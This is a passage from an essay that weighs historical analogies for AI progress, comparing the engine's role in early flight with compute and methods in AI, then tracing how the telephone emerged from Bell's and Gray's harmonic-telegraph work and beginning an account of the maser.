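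Moravec had also raised his estimate of how much computing power AI needed. In 1976 he had put the shortfall at a factor of a million. The PDP-10 ran about 1 million instructions per second (1 MIPS), which implied a need for about 1 million MIPS. He now estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS and that the brain is 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS, a hundred times the earlier figure. An airplane designer can calculate the power needed from weight, speed and drag, but Moravec had no such formula for intelligence, so he scaled up from the retina. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

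*Ripples and Puddles* (2000) disputes the claim that the hardware was already good enough. It allows that this could seem plausible for reasoning but calls it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

Moravec and McCarthy drew opposite conclusions from IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec credited a few good ideas and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that chess machines could examine. McCarthy thought that so much calculation only showed how little the programmers understood about how people play. He pointed out that programs were still very bad at the board game Go in 2007, and suggested that they lacked the human ability to divide a position into parts and analyze each one.

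Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) write in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that AI can now easily defeat any human opponent at Go as well. Both sides can cite this result as support. AlphaZero, one of the programs that mastered the game, searches through possible moves, as Deep Blue did, but it evaluates positions with a neural network. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. AlphaZero needed a new method and a great deal of computing power.

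Recent progress has brought Moravec new supporters. Samuel Albanie, who evaluates AI systems professionally, spent months at Oxford designing specialized programs for computer vision. In early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute did better than his. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, treats Moravec's essay as the founding statement of what he calls the Compute Theory of Everything. He cites measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI models on software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. In early 2024 the best model METR had measured succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 5 minutes. By late 2025 the figure was 4 hours 49 minutes, though with a wide margin of error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its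 current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

Moravec would have expected these gains from faster hardware, and they came in the decade he named in 1998. But AI companies changed their methods during the same years, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the improvement came from hardware. Albanie's version of the flight story is also unreliable. He writes that serious engineers before the Wrights built flapping-wing machines, and he compares Moravec's opponents to people obsessing over lift-to-drag ratios. But George Cayley's fixed-wing layout was a century old when the Wrights flew, and the lift-to-drag ratio was one of the things they improved.

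McCarthy's doubts about the ideas of 1976 have held up fairly well. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, depend on a neural-network design published in 2017. Nobody has shown that anything comparable could run on the computers he thought were fast enough, so events have not supported his more striking claim.

The argument continues over present methods. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a reply to Albanie, accepts that AI needs enough compute but calls it "necessary, but not sufficient". The blog's author considers LLMs a limited architecture and expects further progress to require systems that combine neural networks with the step-by-step manipulation of symbols. METR's figures show that models can do increasingly long software tasks, but they don't show whether the same methods will work for everything else people do.

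### A flying contest in 1492

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, used flight to argue that AI needed more basic science. He was discussing the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the first contest, at Boston's Computer Museum in 1991, each program had to discuss only one topic, and the rules forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsensical replies could pass for whimsy, and five of the ten judges took it for a person.

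Shieber, who had been a referee, thought a technology prize worked only when it had a clear purpose and the task lay just beyond what people could already do. The prize that the Gossamer Condor won met both conditions. When the industrialist Henry Kremer established it in 1959, nobody was actively trying to build human-powered aircraft, but scientists already understood the aerodynamics, physiology and materials involved. MacCready's team needed no basic discovery to win it 18 years later. By contrast, nobody ever collected the prize that a Paris newspaper had once offered for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, at a time when a winning flight in another contest covered one meter.

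Shieber then imagined an annual prize for the highest human-powered flight, set up in 1492, during Leonardo da Vinci's lifetime. A clever contestant wins the first year by putting big springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, too soon to invent the airfoil (the curved wing section that produces lift), so everyone else builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the prize committee announces little progress. But Leonardo has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will matter in the long run even though it doesn't help anyone win the prize.

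Shieber argued that AI was in that state in 1994. In his view, researchers were making progress on the underlying science, but an annual conversation contest could not detect it and would reward tricks instead. He recommended that they leave Turing's test alone and study the basic problems of intelligent behavior.

Shieber's argument is convincing as advice about prizes but incomplete as a way of estimating when AI will arrive, because Shieber never shows that the AI of 1994 resembled the flight science of 1492 rather than that of, say, 1890. Both comparisons fit a field whose machines don't yet work, but the first implies a wait of four centuries and the second a wait of 13 years. Shieber did not claim to know which was right, and wrote that a dramatic demonstration might come "at an unpredictable time in the future".

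His choice of human-powered flight also matters, because an example without engines cannot show that anyone was waiting for one. The power came from a person, and people were about as strong in 1492 as in 1977, so any improvement had to come from knowledge, materials or design.

Machines did not take centuries to hold a conversation. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022, 28 years after Shieber's paper, that LLMs had made substantial progress towards passing Turing's test, and models have improved considerably since then. The Renaissance therefore seems too early a point of comparison, but progress was also slower than the contest's organizers expected in 1991, when they were confident that a machine would pass within 10 to 20 years.

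It is less clear whether the missing science arrived. Zador and colleagues trace current AI to research done decades ago on how brains compute. Their example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual system of cats, published in 1962, which inspired a type of neural network used for images. If discoveries that old were the science AI needed, some of it was already available when Shieber wrote, and the delay had more to do with computing power, the explanation Albanie would choose, or with people not combining existing ideas.

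### Bird muscle and the decade of flight

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo returned to the engine comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) and tried to test it with data. He imagines someone in the late 1800s who argues that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people should be able to build a flying machine within a few years of engines beating bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio. A skeptic objects that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution took an enormous number of generations to produce them.

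Kokotajlo guessed that the optimist would have been right and then checked. He found that the Wright Flyer's engine had about the same power-to-weight ratio as bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines, and Kokotajlo plotted them by date, with a bar marking the ratio for bird muscle. The engines improved over time, and flight came around the time they reached the bar. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented flight but not "which decade flight was invented in".

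For AI, his equivalents of engine power and weight are the size of a neural network and the length of its training. His milestone is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. When he wrote, the largest network was about a thousandth the size of a brain. He wanted to know when AI would become transformative, meaning able to change the world on a very large scale. It might do that without matching people at everything.

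Kokotajlo listed several problems with the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam engine weights were for whole locomotives. Kokotajlo guessed that the engine made up half of that weight, so those points should be somewhat higher. The bar for bird muscle came from one species, though he thought doubling or halving it would leave the picture about the same. He called the case of birds and planes "weak evidence" for expecting transformative AI soon after the milestone, and said he would like to see the same analysis done for other inventions that have a natural counterpart.

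The label is fair, and the airplane's history gives further reasons for caution. The power-to-weight ratio an airplane engine needs depends on the wings and propellers, not on bird muscle, and the Wrights' improvements nearly halved it. Engines also varied widely at any one time. Langley's had over four times the power-to-weight ratio of the Flyer's, so if the Flyer's engine roughly matched bird muscle, the best engines of 1903 were already well past it. The crossing is therefore better described as a period of several years than as a single date.

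Kokotajlo also says that flight control turned out not to be difficult enough to matter. That is debatable, since French builders in 1908 had good engines but still lacked three-axis control. Insight could have shifted the airplane's invention by several years within the same decade. His claim holds if the date only needs to be right to within a decade, but much of the argument about AI is over differences of only a few years.

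Kokotajlo's main argument is about brains and depends less on the graph. He rejects the common claim that AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. He argues that evolution would have produced a complex and efficient brain even if a simple network ten times larger could do the same work, because a brain that size would need far more energy and make birth harder. Engineers don't face those limits. To show that AI is far away, a skeptic would have to name a property of the brain that AI needs and show that researchers won't find it soon after they have networks of the right size.

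Kokotajlo builds such an argument himself from the fact that people learn from much less data than AI does. A machine may need to learn quickly to run a company or lead an army, because the world changes and mistakes can have serious consequences. Making AI systems larger may not help enough, and researchers may need decades to find a better method. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but does not accept it, partly because he had not checked its claims. He suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that airplanes needed a bird's energy efficiency, which they did not.

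Zador and colleagues object to this use of birds. In response to the saying that engineers don't study birds to build better planes, they point out that the pioneers of aviation did study them. More importantly, nobody expects an airplane to do what a bird does. Engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would need to study birds very closely, and many AI researchers do want a machine that matches people. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore weaker for human-level AI than for goals such as transforming the economy, which a machine could do while being very unlike a person.

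Growth in AI ability since 2021 fits his general expectation that bigger networks would make problems easier. It cannot be used to test his timing, because he deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined and allowed that the milestone might be further away than it seemed. Without an agreed milestone, nobody can say when the "few years" after it begin or end. The choice of definition matters because Moravec's two estimates of the brain's power differ by a factor of 100, which would take between six and seven years to cover if computing power doubled every year.

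### Airplanes and the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks agrees that AI has had a breakthrough comparable to the airplane, but thinks that improving on it won't produce human-level AI. *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, which he wrote around 2020, compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders. Around 2010, in his analogy, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "cracked the power to weight ratio" and gave AI its airplane, which would change economies and ordinary life as the real one did. Brooks compares reaching human-level AI to reaching the Moon, which requires a rocket. A rocket works on different principles from an airplane, so improving airplanes wouldn't get anyone there.

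Brooks adds that we don't know how hard the trip is, because we don't know how strong the gravity is. If Earth were twice as wide but equally dense, its surface gravity and the speed needed to reach orbit would both double. A rocket's launch weight rises exponentially with the speed it must reach. If a rocket on our Earth has to weigh 15 times as much at launch as it does with its fuel gone, on the larger Earth it would have to weigh 15², or 225, times as much, and chemical fuel might not be enough. Brooks thinks nobody can now say what human-level AI will take, just as nobody two hundred years ago could have said whether chemical fuel would get people to the Moon.

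Brooks writes that in surveys of experts he usually expects human-level AI to take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person does. He acknowledges that "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works," so the analogy illustrates his opinion but adds no evidence for it. The analogy holds only if human-level AI is like the Moon, which airplanes cannot reach, rather than Australia, which better airplanes could. A reader objected in a comment on the post that there is little between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many useful abilities between the AI of that time and a human mind, and each could teach researchers something about the next.

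Brooks has reviewed his forecasts every year since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up "pretty well" and that he was a little too optimistic overall. He predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed. He counts LLMs as fulfilling this prediction because they won general acceptance in 2023 and the paper behind them dates from June 2017, though he says he had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs.

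The rise of LLMs doesn't refute the Moon analogy, because Brooks expected deep learning to have enormous effects. He can count each improvement in an LLM as an airplane that flies higher. Almost no result short of human-level AI could refute the analogy, so the results so far give it little support.

Some of Brooks's newer forecasts are easier to check. He predicts that by 2036 academic researchers will have tried kinds of neural computation well beyond the simple units, developed by 1960, that current systems use, but that no clear winner will have emerged. If networks of the present kind reach human-level AI before then, the airplane in his analogy will have reached the Moon. He also predicts that humanoid robots' hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired his old tables of forecasts but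 kept these newer ones. Zador and colleagues likewise held in 2022 that no AI could match the physical skills of a four-year-old child or even of simple animals. Brooks's case is stronger if human-level AI must include such skills than if it need only do intellectual work.

### What corresponds to the engine

These writers disagree more about AI than about airplanes. The table shows what each would have to treat as AI's equivalent of the airplane's engine. It includes McCarthy, although he did not use the comparison himself.

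| Writer | The engine in AI | Its condition at the time | What else AI needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Computer speed | About a million times too slow | Experiments on fast machines |
| McCarthy, 1976 | Computer speed | Already sufficient | New ideas |
| Shieber, 1994 | None, as a person supplies the power | Unchanging | Basic science |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Size and training time of neural networks | Largest network a thousandth of a brain | A few years of working out details |
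| Brooks, about 2020 | Deep learning | Good enough for an airplane | Different principles |

Brooks uses the airplane's engine to represent a method, while Moravec uses it to represent hardware. A researcher in 2010 could have had plenty of one and little of the other. Kokotajlo's engine represents a mixture of the two, because training a larger network for longer takes more compute but also depends on the assumption that neural networks are the right thing to enlarge. McCarthy would have classed that assumption as an idea.

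The choice also affects where AI is placed in the history of flight. Writing at about the same time, Kokotajlo compared AI with the flying machines of the late 1800s, and Brooks compared it with the airplanes of 1910. Brooks puts AI further along but expects a longer wait, because he also has a different end point in mind.

None of the comparisons has a good counterpart for the engine's weight. Kokotajlo compares network size and training time to engine power and engine weight, but longer training helps a network, while a heavier engine hurts an airplane. An airplane has to lift its own engine, so the ratio of power to weight mattered more than power alone. A data center doesn't have to lift its computers, and its owners can add more if they can pay for them and supply the electricity, so cost may be the nearest equivalent. Moravec's account of 1960 to 1990 is consistent with this, since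 computers improved throughout but AI researchers could not afford more speed.

The history of flight shows how a weak engine affected an airplane, but not whether compute, deep learning or some undiscovered principle has the same role in AI. To find out, researchers have to change one of these while holding the others fixed and measure how much the results improve.

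## The telephone

On 10 March 1876 Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf in Boston, spoke through an electrical instrument to his assistant Thomas Watson, who understood the words in another room. For more than forty years, physicists had known every electrical effect that Bell used. The telephone therefore looks like better evidence than the airplane that inventions wait for ideas, because Bell needed no equivalent of the airplane's light engine.

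### How a telephone works

Sound is a rapid rise and fall in air pressure. In a telephone's transmitter, a thin membrane in front of the speaker's mouth moves in and out with the pressure, and the transmitter makes an electric current rise and fall in the same pattern. At the other end of the wire, the current runs through an electromagnet, a coil around an iron core that pulls harder on iron as the current grows. The changing pull moves a second membrane, which pushes on the air and reproduces the sound.

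A telegraph needs only a current that the operator can switch on and off, because the pattern of long and short pulses spells out the message. The first people who tried to send sound by electricity used the same kind of current, with a vibrating membrane as the switch. Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, explains that this method reproduced pitch, which depends only on the number of vibrations per second. It lost loudness and timbre, the quality that makes a violin and a voice sound different on the same note. Music was recognizable but speech was not, because listeners tell vowels apart largely by timbre.

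Bell's new idea was a current that never stops and varies continuously with the sound. He called it an "undulatory current". One way to produce it is to vary the resistance of a circuit. By Ohm's law,

current = voltage / resistance

Suppose a 6-volt battery feeds a circuit whose resistance is 100 ohms in silence, so the current is 60 milliamperes. If a quiet sound varies the resistance between 99 and 101 ohms, the current varies between about 59.4 and 60.6 milliamperes. If a louder sound varies it between 90 and 110 ohms, the current varies between about 54.5 and 66.7 milliamperes. If the sound instead opens and closes a switch, the current jumps between 0 and 60 milliamperes in both cases, and the listener can't tell the loud sound from the quiet one.

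The other way is induction. When a piece of iron on the membrane moves near a magnet with a coil around it, the magnetic field through the coil changes and drives a current. The current is weak because all its power comes from the speaker's voice. In a variable-resistance transmitter the battery supplies the power and the voice only controls it, so the signal can be much stronger.

### How old the parts were

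Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy* traces the physics to three discoveries made between 1819 and 1831. Hounshell (1980), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, dates the American telegraph from 1844. With the battery, the electromagnet and the membrane added, the list runs:

| Part | Available from |
|---|---|
| Stretched membrane | Antiquity, in drums |
| Battery (Alessandro Volta) | 1800 |
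| Magnetic effect of a current (Hans Christian Oersted) | 1819 |
| Electromagnet (William Sturgeon) | 1825 |
| Ohm's law (Georg Ohm) | 1827 |
| Induction (Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry) | 1831 |
| Telegraph lines in the United States | 1844 |

Induction is the last physical effect on the list. Bell's first call went only to the next room, so the telegraph line was not strictly necessary, but a telephone that people would pay for needed long wires and someone who knew how to run them.

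### Bourseul and Reis

Charles Bourseul, a French telegraph engineer, published a proposal for an electric telephone in 1854. A person would speak near a flexible disc, the disc would open and close a battery circuit, and a second disc far away would repeat its vibrations. He had the discs, the battery and the wire, but he kept the telegraph's on-and-off current.

Philipp Reis, a schoolmaster near Frankfurt, built an instrument on the same principle, which he called a *Telephon*, and demonstrated it to the city's Physical Society in 1861. A membrane carried a small platinum contact, which broke the circuit when the membrane moved. The receiver was a steel needle inside a coil, mounted on a wooden sounding box. The needle changed length very slightly whenever its magnetism changed, and the box made this audible.

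*Philipp Reis's telephone in Aberdeen* (Reid and Ronke, 2018) reprints an 1863 letter in which Reis explained the device to a London instrument maker. He wrote that the ear judges a tone by the number of vibrations per second, so a membrane that interrupts the current at the same rate will reproduce the tone. This is correct for pitch, but Reis did not explain in the letter how the current could carry a vibration's strength or shape.

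Reis's telephone did transmit some words. He told the society in 1861 that most consonants came across "pretty distinctly" and the vowels less so, as one would expect from a device that reproduces timbre badly. After the meeting a listener, H. F. Peter, suspected that Reis knew the test passages by heart, so he sent him nonsense sentences. Reis heard "the sun is made of copper" as "the sun is made of sugar" and caught only the beginning of "the horse eats no cucumber salad".

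Those fragments got through because the instrument did not work quite as Reis thought. Reid and Ronke explain that weak sounds only changed the pressure between the contacts, which varied the current continuously, while stronger sounds broke the circuit. When the speaker was quiet enough, Reis's telephone therefore worked as a poor version of Bell's. According to Beauchamp, it could transmit speech if the user weighted the armature or tightened the membrane, and handled the instrument very carefully.

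Reid and Ronke conclude that Reis was about a decade too early. He had all the electrical knowledge he needed but did not clearly understand sound waves. They suggest that a phonautograph, a recently invented device that traced the shape of a sound on a blackened surface, would probably have shown him the fault in his transmitter.

This may be right about Reis, who died in 1874, but it doesn't explain why nobody else corrected the fault. More than fifty publications in various countries described his instrument. In 1874 *The Telegrapher*, the leading journal of the American telegraph industry, called it a "mere scientific curiosity", and a patent attorney with expertise in electricity called it a toy. People who could have improved it had apparently decided it wasn't worth the effort.

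### The harmonic telegraph

Neither of the two men who arrived at the telephone in 1876 had set out to build one. Until 1872 an American telegraph wire could carry only one message at a time, so a company that wanted more capacity had to string more wire. That year Western Union, which dominated the business, adopted a system by the Boston electrician Joseph Stearns that sent two messages at once, one from each end. Anyone who could send four or eight stood to get rich. Bell read about Stearns in a newspaper and began his own experiments late in 1872.

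Bell and his rival, Elisha Gray, both chose the harmonic telegraph, which sends several messages along one wire at once, each as a different musical tone with its own tuned receiver at the far end. Michael Gorman, who mapped Bell's surviving sketches in order, explains how this led Bell away from the telegraph's usual on-and-off current. Bell thought that several on-and-off signals sharing a wire would fill one another's gaps and leave the current permanently on. Continuous waves, by contrast, add up to a curve that differs for each mixture of tones.

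Bell had little skill with his hands and, at first, limited knowledge of electricity, but he knew a great deal about speech. His father was a well-known teacher of elocution who had invented an alphabet for teaching the deaf to speak. Bell had also seen diagrams of an apparatus in which the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz used electrically driven tuning forks to imitate vowels. By one account, which Gorman treats cautiously because it dates from 1879, Bell misread the diagrams and thought Helmholtz had sent vowels along a wire. He reasoned that if vowels could travel this way, so could any other sound.

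In 1874 Bell built a phonautograph from the bones of a human ear, hoping that deaf children could learn by comparing the traces of their own speech with a model. The device gave him a direct sense of speech as a continuous wave. That summer he combined this with his telegraph work and sketched a "harp" of many steel reeds over a magnet, which would turn a voice into a current of the same shape. He never built it, because he thought that it would need too many reeds and that a reed vibrating over a magnet could not produce a strong enough current.

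Bell discovered by accident that he was wrong about the current. On 2 June 1875, Watson plucked a stuck reed, and in another room Bell heard a matching reed sound strongly, with overtones. This meant that a single reed could replace the harp. Bell had Watson attach one to a membrane, and by 1 July they could send vocal sounds but no intelligible words.

*Understanding Design Fundamentals*, a paper on creativity in engineering, uses the telephone as an example of combination, in which Bell joined electromagnetism to the structure of the ear. This describes the result fairly, but Bell reached it only after about two and a half years of telegraph experiments, and a mistaken belief that one of his parts was too weak delayed him for most of the last year.

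### What Gray knew

Gray was a professional who had helped build the company that became Western Electric, the leading American maker of electrical equipment, and he knew Western Union's business well. Early in 1874 he found his nephew in the bathroom, using batteries and an induction coil to give himself mild shocks from the zinc bathtub. When the boy rubbed his hand along the tub, the hand hummed at the same pitch as a vibrating reed in the circuit. Gray realized that the wire was carrying the tone, and within weeks he had built transmitters and a receiver that used an electromagnet and a metal diaphragm.

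He saw that the same effect might carry music, several telegraph messages or a voice. He had a good receiver for the voice but no transmitter, and at first he imagined a complicated one with a separate part for every tone. On 1 January 1875 he noticed that changing the pressure between two electrical contacts made his receiver imitate voices. He concluded that a much simpler transmitter would work, but then went back to the telegraph.

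That October Gray wrote to his patent attorney that Bell seemed to be spending all his energy on the "talking telegraph", which was scientifically interesting but had "no commercial value at present". Telegraph companies could already do more business over a line by other methods. Later that month he saw two boys playing with a lovers' telegraph, two cans joined by a taut string, and understood at once how to make an electrical version. A wire attached to the diaphragm would dip into a high-resistance liquid, and its movement would vary the current. Gray knew this would work because his old company had sold adjustable resistors that used a rod in a liquid. He waited more than three months before acting on the idea.

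Hounshell argues that Gray's expertise misled him. Gray compared the telephone with the telegraph by how much business each could do over a line, and judged the telephone inferior. Bell cared about speech and did not have a telegraph expert's sense of what was worth doing. Even after watching Bell demonstrate a working telephone in June 1876, Gray told an associate that its commercial value would be limited.

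The argument is convincing about Gray but less so about experts in general. After Gray's demonstrations in 1874, one Western Union official predicted that operators would eventually talk to one another instead of telegraphing. Bell's backer, Gardiner Hubbard, was an enthusiast who considered Western Union an enemy of progress, yet he too pressed Bell to drop the telephone and finish the telegraph. The reward for a better telegraph was large and certain, so a sensible investor with no professional habits could make the same mistake as Gray.

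### 14 February 1876

Hubbard submitted Bell's patent application on 14 February 1876. Gray was in Washington to file other applications, and later the same day he submitted a caveat, a notice that he had a concept and meant to develop it. *What Technology Wants* puts Gray three hours ahead, but Gray's own attorney wrote at the time that the caveat arrived second. The attorney and Gray's backer advised him to let the matter go, and he did. Bell received his patent on 7 March, three days before he had a telephone that carried clear speech.

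When Bell did succeed, he used a liquid transmitter much like the one in Gray's caveat, and people have accused him of theft ever since. His patent mentions varying the resistance with a liquid, but Beauchamp reports that this passage was missing from a version Bell had notarized shortly before. The patent examiner owed one of Bell's lawyers a good deal of money. He swore in October 1885 that he had not shown Bell the caveat, then swore in 1886 that he had.

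Seth Shulman's *The Telephone Gambit* (2008) concludes that Bell stole the key idea. American Heritage (2008) called the book "critically flawed", and Invention & Technology objects that the liquid transmitter was not the key idea. It spilled and was hard to adjust, and Bell soon abandoned it. The telephones he sold used induction, which he had been working on since before the caveat existed. Tests at the Smithsonian in the 1960s found that neither man's liquid design was practical. Even if Bell copied the liquid transmitter, he already had the principle of a continuous current and the type of instrument he later sold, so the date of the telephone hardly changes.

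The coincidence of the date is also less remarkable than it looks, because Bell and Gray were competing for the same reward. Their competition had started soon after Western Union adopted Stearns's system. Bell learned of Gray's work in the spring of 1874 and sped up his own, and by late 1875 each man suspected the other of spying.

Other claimants came forward later, including Antonio Meucci, an Italian-born machinist who said he had invented a speaking telegraph in Havana in 1849 or 1850. He filed a caveat in 1871 but no full application, and said this was because an explosion on the Staten Island ferry had left him an invalid. *What Technology Wants* credits him with a patent in 1860, but Beauchamp records only the caveat. A federal court rejected Meucci's account in 1887. If it were true, the telephone would have followed the discovery of induction by less than twenty years.

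An American patent was valid only if its holder was the "first and true" inventor, so companies that wanted to escape Bell's monopoly looked for an earlier inventor. A Philadelphia syndicate backed Meucci's claim. Lawyers for Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, collected 8,000 pages of testimony that he had built telephones in the 1860s and early 1870s, but the judge suggested that he was a charlatan. Sylvanus Cushman said he had heard frogs croaking through his apparatus in 1851. A long list of inventors is therefore weaker evidence that the telephone was inevitable than it appears, because some of the claims were promoted for use in lawsuits, although those of Bell, Gray and Reis are much better documented.

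### A telephone worth buying

After his success with the liquid transmitter, Bell went back to induction. He showed an improved induction telephone at the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia in June 1876, and in February 1877 he spoke from Salem, Massachusetts, to Watson in Boston, about 15 miles away. Hounshell considers the first commercial telephones, which appeared that year, little more than improved versions of the instruments of 1875.

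Morus (2026), in *The story of the first telephone call*, writes that people admired the telephone in its first months but could not see a use for it, since the telegraph already carried messages and there was nobody to call. A telephone becomes more useful as more people get one, so the first few are hard to sell however well they work.

Western Union changed its mind quickly once telephones were on the market. *The Holding of the Business*, a chapter in a history of the telephone, describes how Western Union's chief electrical expert, Frank Pope, spent six months examining Bell's patents. The company set up its own telephone business in 1878 and soon overtook Bell's licensees in New York and Chicago. It had bought the rights to an improved transmitter by Thomas Edison, in which the membrane changed the resistance of a piece of carbon by pressing on it.

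Beauchamp judges that the new transmitters by Edison, Emile Berliner and Francis Blake were "indispensable" in making the telephone commercially viable. Bell's company had already sold telephones without them, but the business needed them to grow, because a battery-powered signal could travel further and still be clear.

### Whether it could have come decades earlier

Edison's transmitter used no newly discovered effect, although the improved transmitters are the best evidence that the telephone had to wait for a part. It relied on the way a contact's resistance changes under pressure, which had already happened in Reis's instrument in 1861 and on Gray's workbench in 1875. Edison later testified that he had been trying to make Reis's transmitter carry speech. The carbon came from soot. He had to do a lot of experimenting, but people could have started much earlier.

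The missing part may also have been scientific knowledge. If an inventor had to know that speech is a continuous wave with a particular shape, the part that held up the telephone might be the phonautograph of 1857 or Helmholtz's book on sound, first published in 1863. The wait until 1876 would then be 19 or 13 years. Bell relied on both, but Gray arrived at a similar design through observations of a bathtub and a children's toy, which suggests that the acoustics helped but wasn't essential.

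The state of the electrical trade is a stronger reason to doubt that the telephone could have come much earlier. Bell's early apparatus was so crude that one device would not run for more than a few seconds. It improved when Hubbard paid for an electrical expert and a professional instrument maker. The telegraph had created much of the demand for such people. American companies had strung about 50,000 miles of telegraph wire by 1865 and 250,000 miles by 1875. By 1874 batteries and coils were common enough for a boy to play with them in the bath. An inventor in 1835 knew the same physics but had far fewer suppliers and no telegraph network whose owners would pay for a way to send more messages over each wire.

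The waiting time depends on what counts as a telephone and on whether we start from the physics or from the telegraph.

| Telephone | Year | Years after induction (1831) | Years after the American telegraph (1844) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis's, for music and some words | 1861 | 30 | 17 |
| Bell's, for clear speech | 1876 | 45 | 32 |
| The first that people could buy | 1877 | 46 | 33 |
| With the improved transmitters | 1877–78 | 46–47 | 33–34 |

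The physics is the fairer starting point for a telephone that merely works, which took 45 years, or 30 if Reis's half-intelligible instrument counts. The telegraph is fairer for a telephone worth buying, which took 33 years. If a commercial telephone needed the large telegraph industry of 1865, the wait was only 12 years, although no particular year marks when the industry became large enough.

Most of these waits are longer than the airplane's. Crawford's scale allows two or three decades after a scientific discovery, but the telephone took 45 years from the discovery of induction to clear speech. A telephone in the 1850s seems quite possible, at least as a demonstration. Bourseul had described most of one by then, and Reis's 1861 telephone needed only adjustment and a better understanding of how it worked.

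Marginal Revolution classes the telephone with ideas "of their time", which several people have at once because conditions have become right. *What Technology Wants* also uses Bell and Gray as evidence that inventions are inevitable. But the supporting technology had existed for decades when the two men began. The recent change was Western Union's adoption of the Stearns system in 1872, which gave inventors a strong reason to study how a wire could carry several tones. Within four years, Bell and Gray had each designed a telephone. Inventors may therefore reach the same idea at about the same time because of a new incentive rather than a newly available component.

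### The telephone in arguments about AI

Writers on AI use the telephone as an analogy much less than the airplane, and not always to discuss timing. *Generative AI as Support, Not Replacement, in Human-Centered Design* (2026) compares the public reaction to AI with the "War on Telephone Poles" that *The New York Times* reported in 1889, when property owners sawed down new poles or guarded their sidewalks with rifles. The comparison is about how people receive a technology that disrupts their surroundings, not when AI will reach some level of ability.

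The telephone is a better example than the airplane for arguing that AI lacks only an idea, because its parts really did lie unused for decades. But during those decades very few people were trying to send speech by wire, and most experts thought it pointless, whereas AI already attracts enormous investment and many researchers. The four years between the Stearns system and Bell's telephone are therefore a closer comparison than the 45 years between the discovery of induction and the telephone. They suggest that a combination as accessible as the telephone would not stay undiscovered for long, though they don't show that AI has such a combination to find.

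## The maser, the Analytical Engine and the field-effect transistor

The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, is a stronger example than the telephone of an invention whose parts existed before anyone thought of combining them. Potter cites it in his 2026 study. In contrast, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, and the field-effect transistor, the switch in nearly every computer chip, still had no working example decades after their inventors described them.

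### How a maser amplifies

A molecule can have only certain amounts of energy. In its lowest energy state, called the ground state, it can absorb radiation whose wavelength matches the step up to a higher, excited state. An excited molecule can drop back down and emit the same radiation unprompted, as happens in a candle flame. In 1917 Albert Einstein showed that radiation of the matching wavelength can also make an excited molecule emit more of the same radiation, which strengthens the wave. Physicists call this stimulated emission. Experimenters confirmed it in the 1920s, according to Optica, a society for optical science, but it seemed to be of only academic interest.

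The difficulty is that passing radiation is just as likely to lift a ground-state molecule as to bring an excited one down. Whether the wave grows depends on which kind of molecule is more common. In a gas at temperature *T*, the ratio is

excited / ground = e^(−*hf* / *kT*)

where *f* is the frequency of the radiation and *h* and *k* are constants of nature. For microwaves of 1.25 cm at room temperature this comes to about 0.996, or 996 excited molecules for every 1,000 in the ground state. For red light it is about 10⁻³⁰. The ground state always has the majority, so an ordinary gas absorbs more than it emits. To get amplification, somebody has to create a population inversion, a sample in which most of the molecules are excited.

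Even then, a wave gains very little in one pass through the gas. Radio engineers had strengthened weak amplifiers since the 1910s with feedback, which sends part of the output back through the amplifier. If a microwave gains 1 percent each time it crosses the gas and loses 0.5 percent at the walls, it is about 140 times stronger after 1,000 crossings. As long as the gain exceeds the loss, the amplifier needs no outside signal and becomes an oscillator, because a little stray radiation grows into a steady wave.

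### Townes in 1951

The maser came out of a problem with radar. During the Second World War American engineers shortened radar's wavelength from 3 cm to 1.25 cm, and its range fell from at least 75 miles to about 15, probably because water vapor absorbed the waves. After the war physicists bought surplus radar parts cheaply and measured which microwaves other molecules absorbed. In 1948 one of them counted at least 100 papers on the subject since the war and only one from before it. Both the physicists and the armed forces wanted wavelengths of a few millimeters or less, but microwave tubes small enough to generate them were very hard to build and overheated.

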